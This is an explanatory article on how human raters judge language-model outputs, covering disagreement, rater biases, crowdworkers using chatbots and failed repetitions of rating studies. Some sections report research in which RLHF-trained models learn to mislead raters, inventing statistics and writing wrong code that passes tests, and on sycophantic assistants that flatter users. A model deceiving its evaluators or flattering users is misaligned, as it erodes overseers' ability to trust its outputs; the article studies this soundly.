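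A customer receives only one message, so the bank has to decide which replies to send, but it can still keep each rater's vote. It might send replies that every rater approves, discard those that every rater rejects, and have a manager read the ones on which raters disagree.

A model might not be much help in finding the replies people disagree about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the split in people's votes on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series had been trained on problems with a single right answer. On the most divisive items, they beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons.

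### Three drafts and no majority

Even with every vote on record, the bank may find that the votes don't identify a best reply. Suppose a customer's refund is late and the bank is considering three new drafts, all of them true (unrelated to the earlier Drafts A and B):

- Reply A apologises, gives the new date, offers a £20 credit and mentions the complaints procedure in one line.
- Reply B gives the new date in two sentences.
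- Reply C gives the new date and the full complaints notice.

The customer wants the credit and dislikes small print. The support agent likes short replies and would rather send the standard notice than ask a manager to approve a credit. The compliance officer wants the full notice but would accept the one line.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A | B | C |
| Support agent | B | C | A |
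| Compliance officer | C | A | B |

Reply A beats reply B by two votes to one, because the customer and the compliance officer prefer it. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Every reply loses to another, so there is no majority choice. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. None of the three people is careless or confused, and asking them again would produce the same result.

A knockout contest would produce a winner, but which reply won would depend on the order of the rounds. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, A wins overall. If C meets A first, B wins overall. Awarding two points for each first place and one for each second produces a tie, with three points for each reply.

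Weighting the groups breaks the tie. If the customer's ranking counts for 50%, the agent's for 20% and the compliance officer's for 30%, A wins with 1.3 points to B's 0.9 and C's 0.8. If the weights are 20%, 30% and 50%, C wins with 1.3. As with rubric items, the weights decide the result, so the bank should choose them openly. A company that averages all its raters weights each group by its size without noticing. On a panel of forty customers and five compliance officers, the customers get eight times as much weight as the compliance officers.

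Whichever of the three holds a veto can get their favourite reply by striking out their last choice. If the compliance officer strikes out B, for example, C beats A, and C is her first choice. The bank should therefore limit the veto to replies that break a written rule. If all three replies are lawful, the compliance officer's ranking is a preference like everyone else's. But if the law requires some mention of the complaints procedure, she can strike out B for a reason that anyone can check.

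Reporting results by group doesn't settle which reply to send, but it keeps the average from misleading readers. All three replies have the same average rank, so a manager who saw only that figure might conclude that they are equally good and that nobody minds which one is sent. The breakdown would show that each reply is somebody's last choice.

For routine replies, the best remedy is probably to set the criteria before anyone sees the drafts, so that people argue about the complaints notice once instead of in every case. The bank might require every reply to give a date and mention the complaints procedure, and use the customer's preference to choose among the replies that do. Under these rules, the bank would choose A. The rules still favour someone, but the people they affect can read them and object. The bank should also expect to amend the rules, because people revise their criteria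 once they see outputs.

The bank can also often write a better draft. Fleisig and colleagues observe that when one person wants a text to be concise and another wants it to be free of discrimination, a new text may satisfy both. A fourth reply with an apology, the date and one line on complaints might suit the agent and the compliance officer better than their second choices. But it would leave out the £20, and rewording the reply cannot settle whether the customer should get that money.

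### What crowdworkers, experts and users know

Raters often stand in for the people whose judgement the company wants. A customer knows what she was trying to do and whether she understood the reply. An expert knows whether the reply is correct and what it leaves out. Without a briefing, a crowdworker lacks both kinds of knowledge, but can say how the text reads to someone outside the company.

Users can be poor judges of whether advice is right. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts rated models' advice on abuse carried out through technology, and ordinary participants rated how confident they felt in following it and how difficult that would be. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the 22 responses that experts had labelled perfect and the rest. With so few perfect responses, the study could have missed a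 modest difference, but people could not have relied on these ratings to identify the sound advice.

Lay people also see more empathy in a text than specialists do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and median agreement between the two groups was 0.33. The paper's term for this is "empathy inflation". The term is fair if the experts' frameworks are the standard, but a customer who feels understood isn't mistaken about her own feeling.

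Some of the gap between lay people and experts is noise that averaging can reduce. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), both groups rated how far emotional-support replies soothe, reframe or endorse. Agreement between two lay raters was only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on these three qualities, but the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. On endorsement, the two experts agreed with each other at about the same level, 0.40.

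Averaging can't help when groups of raters respond to different things. Narayanan compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same news summaries. The system that wrote a summary accounted for between 18% and 34% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article the summary was about, so they were useless for ranking the systems.

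The crowdworkers may not be to blame, since they had passed a screening and the experts had an extra round in which they saw each other's scores. Narayanan therefore draws no conclusion about either group's skill. A company can run the same check on its own raters. If average ratings vary with the topic of the enquiry but never with the assistant that answered it, more ratings of the same kind won't help the company choose an assistant.

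Experts' knowledge can also mislead them. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, experts tended to mark relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't express. Given a sentence about a physician who was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, they marked haemophilia as causing the disease. Crowdworkers read more literally. Across 12 relations, the crowd's accuracy averaged 81% and the experts' 79%, which Aroyo and Welty take as evidence against the belief that experts are better. But without one relation, "associated with", the experts average 84% and the crowd 80%.

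The task was to label sentences, not to judge their quality, but the same blind spot could affect judgements of a contract summary. A lawyer may fill in a missing step from memory and find the summary clear, while the purchasing manager cannot follow it. It makes sense to ask the lawyer whether the summary is correct and complete, and the manager whether she knows what to do after reading it.

### Ratings and business results

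Comparing the ratings of different groups doesn't show which group best predicts what customers will do. Most published evaluations only measure opinions of a text, so a company will usually have to test this itself. The bank could take enquiries that have two accurate replies, one that its agents prefer and one that a panel of customers prefers, send one of the two at random, and compare how many people write again within three weeks of receiving each.

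The random choice matters because difficult enquiries tend to get both lower-rated replies and more follow-up messages, however the replies are worded. The bank also has to send some replies that its raters liked less, because otherwise it can't learn whether those replies would have done worse.

Such a test needs many customers. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 people who received the agents' favourite replies write again, compared with 120 of the 1,000 who received the panel's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. Rare outcomes require even more customers. If one reply in 1,000 leads to a complaint that a regulator upholds, the test would produce about two such complaints, far too few to tell whether the compliance officer's ratings predict them.

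Choosing a business result also means choosing whose interests to measure. A resolution rate may count a customer who gave up as a success, and a sales figure includes a sale to a customer who didn't need the account she bought. If the bank found that Reply A kept the most customers, B took the least staff time and C led to the fewest complaints, it would still have to decide which of these mattered most.

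## Features of a text that mislead raters

Raters who want the same thing and have read the same instructions can still all be wrong, because some features of a text make it seem better than it is. Draft A's deadline, for example, sounds definite even though it is false. A bias that raters share does more harm than random disagreement, because adding raters reduces random errors but not the shared bias.

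Suppose the bank has many pairs of drafts like A and B, one fluent but false and the other true. Raters independently choose the better draft in each pair.

| Each rater picks the true draft | Two raters agree | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 30% of the time | 58% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% of the time | 82% | 1% | Almost never |

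A larger panel corrects most of the raters' mistakes when they are right 70% of the time, but makes the result worse when fluent wording leads 70% of them to choose the false draft. Agreement between raters is 58% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. With even more persuasive wording, agreement rises to 82% and the majority is almost always wrong.

The same thing happens with scores. If *b* is the bias that all raters share, *s*² is the variance of their individual errors and *k* is the number of raters, then

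expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *s*²/*k*

When *b* and *s* both equal one point, the error falls from 2 with one rater to 1.2 with five and 1.01 with a hundred, but adding more raters can't bring it below 1.

### Confident tone

The best-known experiment on tone is dated, since it used models from 2023. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure of the topic. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves.

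| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. But the researchers' percentages rest on small numbers. They are consistent with 14 faulty answers out of 57 in the authoritative group and 6 out of 48 in the unsure group, so chance could explain that difference. The unsure answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. It is clearer that crowdworkers missed most errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident.

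Ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the problem. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues mixed in replies written for a different request, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was fairly high, at 0.64. However, they also marked the misplaced replies as less factual, although answering the wrong request does not make a statement false. Their general impression of each reply seems to have influenced their answers to specific questions.

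Raters need the evidence in front of them, such as the refund rule beside the reply, as well as the usual remedy of checking facts separately from style. These crowdworkers had a separate question about facts, and it was not enough. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) describes a more elaborate way to present evidence for summaries. One model defends the summary's claims and another challenges them, both citing numbered sentences in the source, and a person decides. Three annotators reached an average agreement of 0.58 on whether the summaries were faithful, compared with 0.79 when matching summaries to a list of key facts. The method makes evidence easier to find, but agreement of 0.58 is moderate and doesn't measure how often the annotators were right.

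It also helps if raters check facts before giving an overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores tracked errors more closely when the same raters had just looked for those errors. This is probably partly because raters try to be consistent with their own answers. It would be safer for the bank to have one employee compare dates and amounts with the customer's record, and another judge the tone of the replies that pass.

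### Length and formatting

A preference for longer or better-formatted replies can be reasonable. A customer may find a deadline more easily if it is in bold. The preference misleads when it changes raters' judgments of something else, such as whether the deadline is correct.

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators have called themselves LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking of models changed once the operators controlled for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. Such an adjustment adds a term for style to the usual formula for predicting votes:

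log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + *w* × (style of A − style of B)

The weight *w*, estimated from the votes, measures how much voters reward a feature. The site can then rank models by strength alone.

Newer results suggest that each feature has a modest effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined votes on Compar:IA, a similar French site. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The estimate was 27% before the researchers adjusted for other formatting, because answers with more bold text also tend to have more headings and lists. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on people's choices.

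*Judging the Judges* (2026) directly tested whether people prefer formatted answers, but the test was small and the result inconclusive. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers, one formatted and one in plain prose, and preferred the formatted one in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Random guessing would produce a share at least that high nearly one time in five.

When a company compares two similar versions of its assistant, an advantage of four percentage points could easily decide which one wins.

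Longer work is harder to assess. In the legal comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. The lawyers picked the better version only 66.9% of the time, so they were not just choosing the longer text, which would have given more accurate results. In 300 later judgements by twelve of the lawyers, length was associated with an estimated two thirds or so of their edge. The rewriting that lengthened the weaker versions may also have changed their quality.

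Statistical adjustment can't fully separate length from quality. If one assistant writes longer replies because it explains the complaints procedure, adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone, though LMArena acknowledges that a positive tone may go together with better answers. A change in the ranking after adjustment is evidence that style was related to votes, not that the new ranking is more accurate. A simpler option for a company with its own raters is to put every draft into the template that customers will see, with the same length limit, before anyone rates it.

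### Order of presentation

Some raters favour whichever answer comes first. In *Judging the Judges*, a third volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, always with the same stated confidence. The researchers left these votes out of the formatted answer's 57% share. Including them would have raised that share to 71% if the formatted answer had always come first, or lowered it to about 54% if the order had been randomised, because the volunteer's votes would then have split about evenly.

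Showing answers in random order turns a rater's preference for one position into noise. The habit still wastes that rater's judgements, but it no longer favours one kind of answer, and other raters' votes can outweigh it. A company can also show some pairs twice, in opposite orders, to identify raters who are choosing by position. Random ordering can't remove the effect of a confident tone, because the tone is part of the answer.

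The order in which raters see the options doesn't always affect their choice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three assistants and choose one to continue with, and found no sign that they favoured the first one they tried. This may be because people remember a conversation better than a paragraph they have skimmed. Randomising the order takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to check first whether a task needs it.

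### Untrained raters and machine-written text

Raters can also rely on outdated ideas about what machines write badly. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowdworkers whether people or machines had written a set of stories, news articles and recipes. Each crowdworker judged five texts. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

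Participants who couldn't identify the author may still have judged quality well, since the machine's recipe may have been just as good. The reasons they gave are more worrying. Of those the researchers sampled, 47% concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Some participants thought bad grammar was a sign of a machine, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Raters who look for faults of this kind are likely to miss a wrong deadline in a fluent reply.

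Clark and colleagues then tried three short forms of training on new participants. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice, 55% with three practice texts and explanations, and 53% with side-by-side comparisons of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts had a statistically significant effect overall. They changed what participants looked at more than they improved accuracy, as the share of participants' reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%. Agreement between participants stayed at 0.11 or below, and the groups that agreed more were not more accurate.

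Longer experience seems to help much more. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that in a pilot study only the annotator who edited machine text every day was highly accurate. The researchers then recruited four more frequent users with similar backgrounds, who were also accurate. However, the researchers were looking for the upper limit of human ability and kept only people who passed a test, so the result reflects selection as well as experience. The task was also to detect machine text rather than judge its quality.

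Evaluators usually blind raters to which model or person wrote a text so that the source doesn't affect their ratings, but experienced raters may recognise it anyway, as experts may have done in *GDPval*. A company can ask raters to guess the author after they give their verdict, then check whether verdicts differ between those who guessed "machine" and those who guessed "human". Putting all drafts into one house style should also hide some clues. Detection studies measure how often people recognise machine text, but not how recognition changes their ratings, so they don't show how much blinding improves a result.

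### Training models on ratings

Developers also use ratings to train models, which can make raters' biases more harmful. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour confident wording, training will tend to produce more of it. Raters who share that preference may then rate the new model higher, even if it is no more accurate.

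*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real raters. The researchers used tasks with known answers so they could count the raters' mistakes. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

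The reading model's training had two versions, one using people's ratings of similar arguments and the other using votes from Chatbot Arena. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
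| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. When ratings of arguments were used as the reward, raters did worse than chance.

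The trained model's outputs misled raters who were trying as hard as before. In the reading task, raters used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In one case, a rater accepted a wrong answer because the trained model had supported it with invented statistics. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

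The raters had three minutes to judge passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too long to read carefully in that time, which helps explain why over 40% of verdicts were wrong even before training. The models were small ones from 2023. For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human ratings, because this resembled how the students judged programs. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. So where a company can check whether an answer is correct, it should train on that check rather than on human approval.

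Later work on preference data is less alarming. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the gap was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Ratings can teach a model to flatter, but how strongly they do so depends on the topic and how the ratings are collected.

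### Assistants that agree with the user

People often prefer an assistant that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the responses of a sycophantic assistant, which flatters and affirms the user, about 9% higher in quality. When the 500 people in the 2026 study chose among a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say they chose it because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

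*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time and the ordinary version 59.6%. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. Those who used the ordinary version gave higher ratings for satisfaction (4.41 versus 3.76 on a five-point scale) and trust (4.26 versus 3.73).

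The participants were discussing opinions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its willingness to disagree. A version instructed to agree even at the expense of accuracy finished with the right answer only 8.7% of the time under pressure, and its ratings did not differ significantly from the ordinary version's.

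The bank could write test enquiries in which the customer insists on a wrong refund date, count how often the assistant gives in, and report that figure beside customer satisfaction. Polite and blunt corrections would count the same for accuracy, so raters could then say which they prefer.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used user ratings both in training its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and in deciding to release it. According to OpenAI, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and it can't isolate the effect of the ratings because OpenAI made several changes at once.

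The company's expert testers were uneasy before release, but it had no specific test for sycophancy that might have backed them up. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the old version on Monday.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the experts' "vibe checks". The user trial also measured human judgement, and its result was misleading, so the case does not show that human judgement is more reliable than metrics. It is evidence against using brief approval from users as a gold standard, particularly when developers have trained the model on the same kind of approval.

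The expert testers' unease counts in favour of human evaluation, but how much depends on how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure. The company has since said it will let such judgements block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised a test for sycophancy, which is probably the more dependable fix now that the fault is known.

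### Picking the best of many scores

A developer can raise its score on a public voting site without improving its model. Scores from votes contain some luck, so if a developer enters ten versions privately and publishes only the best result, that result will probably be too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for allowing a small group of providers to do this, and named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. One provider tested 27 private versions. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough on the site's scale to go from winning 50% of votes to winning 64% against the same opponent. Entering several versions also gave an advantage in experiments on the real site, even when the models were identical or nearly so.

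LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed the feedback and promised improvements, including an explicit statement that every provider may test several versions and clear labels for retired models. It also argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly". Fresh votes should correct a score that was high by chance, but they won't remove the advantage a developer gained by choosing the version whose style voters like best. Willison points out that some of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s authors had submitted models to the site themselves, as they disclose. This gives them a stake in the dispute, but it doesn't explain the result with identical models.

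A company can easily make the same mistake. If the bank tries ten sets of instructions for its assistant and keeps the one with the highest rating, it should have people rate new replies written with those instructions before it reports a score.

### Raters who use language models

Some crowdworkers now hand their work to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate of how many do this, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text that 33% to 46% had used a model.

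Newer estimates of how many crowd workers use language models vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected model use by 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The rate on Prolific may be higher for other work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using models for open-ended questions.

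These studies measured written answers, so they don't establish how often people use models to rate text. Clicking a rating takes little effort, so raters have less reason to use a model, but a click also leaves no pasted text as evidence. In Xu and Malkin's survey, respondents suspected of using a model answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. They may have been clicking carelessly, since only 67.4% of them passed a simple reading check that all the chatbots the researchers tried had passed, compared with 90.9% of the other respondents.

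Machine-assisted ratings could look unusually reliable. People suspected of using machine help wrote answers that were more alike than other people's, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35. If five raters paste the same two drafts into the same chatbot, the bank may mistake the chatbot's repeated opinion for strong agreement among the raters. If it then uses those ratings to check a model judge, it will be comparing one model with another.

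The choice of platform seems to matter more than any rule. Xu and Malkin suspected four of 50 Prolific participants of using AI. They suspected none of another 50 whom they had asked not to use it, but a difference this small could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. They recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI use. A company collecting ratings could also require a short reason for some verdicts, which would give it text to examine.

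When a company gives its raters a model's help, they may adopt the model's verdict instead of forming their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, showed annotators the model's answer only after they had recorded their own. This preserved a record of what people had decided without the model, and the model's answers still revealed several examples that the annotators had overlooked.

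## Missing documentation and failed repetitions

Biases that raters share and verdicts they borrow from chatbots are easier to discover if another team can run the same study with different raters. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, consider it a basic requirement that an evaluation supports the same conclusions when someone repeats it, particularly if researchers use it to test metrics. Suppose one group of raters prefers assistant X to assistant Y, and a second group, recruited and briefed in the same way, prefers Y. A metric that scores X higher agrees with the first study and contradicts the second, so the bank still can't tell whether the metric is accurate.

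### What a second team needs to know

Suppose the bank reports that raters preferred its new assistant in 60% of comparisons. To check the figure, a colleague needs to know what question the raters answered, what guidelines they had, and whether they could see the refund rule. She also needs to know who the raters were, which enquiries they saw, and how the bank chose them. The result can also depend on how the analyst treats ties. With 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, the win rate is 60% if a tie counts as half a win, 62.5% if ties are dropped, and 50% if only outright wins count.

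*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording the details of a single human evaluation experiment. It uses multiple-choice questions where possible so that readers can compare studies.

### What researchers report

Most published studies leave out much of this information. Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers published at the main language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used three language models to pick out 1,891 that seemed to study long-form text and use human evaluation. They then sampled 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, found that 284 met both conditions, and checked those 284 for 20 details about their human evaluations.

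The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Some details don't apply to every design, but Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any description of the raters | 71% |
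| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the researchers found the raters | 35% |
| How they settled disagreements | 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure careful rating | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Fewer than one paper in ten gave any measure of statistical uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. Where papers reported the figures, the typical study had three raters and 170 texts, although the number of texts ranged from 10 to 23,040. About half of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement between raters. Of the papers that described their raters, 13% used their own authors, who have an interest in the result.

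The count gives all 20 details equal weight, although an evaluation is much harder to repeat when the paper omits the raters' guidelines than when it omits their pay. It also measures reporting rather than quality, so a paper can score well despite a badly worded question, or lose credit because a careful team forgot to mention that it trained its raters. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however thin, so their percentages probably overstate how well the field documents its evaluations.

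The paper's own coding had limits too. The team checked its coders against the lead researchers on only five papers, where they agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions (a kappa of 0.51). An example paragraph elsewhere in the paper, included to show how briefly a team can report such details, gives 73% and 0.54 for the same kind of question. Coding errors of this size could shift some percentages by several points, but they wouldn't change the overall findings.

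The survey covers research papers, and companies publish too little about their internal tests for anyone to make a similar count. Peer reviewers can at least ask a researcher for missing details.

### Earlier searches for usable studies

Researchers had noticed missing documentation before chatbots were common in business. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations of single qualities such as readability. The papers used 204 names for what the researchers judged to be 71 distinct qualities. In 58% of the evaluations the paper didn't define the quality, and in 65% it didn't give the question raters answered.

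Even the figure of 71 is uncertain, because it was often hard to tell what a paper had measured. When nine of the researchers separately classified the qualities in a few test papers, their agreement was only 0.12 (Krippendorff's alpha). They revised their guidelines again before the final count.

The habit of using three raters also predates current models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 41 papers from a 2019 conference. Of their experiments, 57% collected three ratings per text, and most used 100 texts or fewer. For 34% of the experiments, the papers didn't report how many ratings each text received.

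*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for studies to repeat. The researchers began with 177 papers and set aside 61, for instance because a repetition would cost more than $2,000 or need specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the other 116 published enough information to repeat the study. The researchers emailed all 116 papers' authors, and 39% replied. Many replies didn't help, most often because the author had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. The researchers ended up with all the details they needed for 15 of the 116 papers, or 13%.

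Researchers chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes such flaws, including code that loaded the wrong outputs, participants excluded without a fixed rule, and published figures that didn't match the data. In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024) trace many mistakes to manual steps and recommend automating as many of these as is practical. The bank could do this with a short program that pairs the replies, shuffles their order and counts the votes.

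### What happened when other labs repeated the studies

After this search, the researchers changed the plan for ReproHum, their project for repeating published rating studies. They first filled the gaps and corrected the errors in an experiment, then had two university labs repeat it separately. They reported the results through ReproNLP, a yearly exercise also open to other teams.

One way to compare a repetition with the original is to measure the gap between their scores. For two studies, ReproNLP's measure is almost exactly this gap as a percentage of the average score, after shifting the scale to start at zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 4.71 and 3.85 become 3.71 and 2.85, a gap of 26%. The organisers call anything up to about 10% good and anything above about 30% poor.

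A company choosing between systems will usually care more about whether a repetition ranks them in the same order. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports 14 repetitions of nine experiments by ReproHum's partner labs, in which 87 of 113 pairs of systems kept their original order. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) adds eight repetitions of six experiments, in which 29 of 41 pairs did. In total, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Half of the 22 repetitions kept every pair in its original order.

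The 75% figure corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. In *SummEval*, ROUGE-1 reached roughly the same tau against the experts' ratings of consistency and fluency. A metric that reaches 0.5 against a single rating study may therefore agree with it about as well as another rating study would. But the two figures come from different systems and tasks, so they don't show that ROUGE is as good as a second panel of raters.

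The results varied widely between experiments. Where the table gives two results, two labs repeated the experiment.

| Raters' task | Raters in each repetition | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the paraphrase closer in meaning to a sentence | 120 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Pick the best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Score meeting summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness | 4 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
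| Rank three explanations of a fact-check | 3 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Score from 0 to 100 how well a rewrite keeps the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Look for factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |

In the original study of scientific definitions, both raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. In the repetition, the figures were 57% and 54%. A company comparing the two systems would have seen a large difference in accuracy in the original study but almost none in the repetition.

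To judge which result was more credible, Belz and colleagues gave the raters' task to language models, which ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. They caution that the second lab may have done nothing wrong and happened to find unusual raters. The check reverses the usual practice of using human ratings to test whether a model's judgement is sound.

The two labs that repeated the fact-checking experiment got opposite results. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, found the same ranking as the original study, with the reference explanation ahead of two written by models. The other lab's raters put the reference explanation last. Both labs also had the original experiment's raw responses, but neither could reproduce the published scores from them, and the two labs' recalculations didn't match.

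Some changes in ranking matter less. In one experiment, people counted redundant statements in texts from six systems. The original study found zero or one for each of the four best systems, while the repetition found between 9 and 13. The ranking of those four changed, but the same two systems were far behind in both studies.

Raters can also give repeatable answers to a muddled question. In one study, raters scored the "readability" of questions and answers for children's stories, with the word defined as both correct grammar and clear language. Two later repetitions found the same order within all three pairs. That is evidence of reliability, but the scores don't show whether the raters were judging grammar or clarity.

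### Which studies repeat best

Belz and colleagues compared all 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025 and found that scores tended to be closer when a study had more raters, a simpler task and fewer possible answers. The average gap was 16% for questions that asked raters to compare outputs and 23% for questions about one output at a time. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a stricter panel lowers single-output scores but doesn't necessarily change which output is rated higher in a comparison.

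These patterns come from comparing very different studies, not from a controlled test. One study with only three raters had gaps below 10% on all three of its questions. Part of the pattern also comes from how the gap is calculated. If one study counts no errors and the other counts even one, the gap is about 200%, the maximum.

Some original studies were probably too small to answer their question. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated an experiment on fluency, then ran it again with a broader range of participants, with the same participants at different times, and with a new definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task may have been ambiguous.

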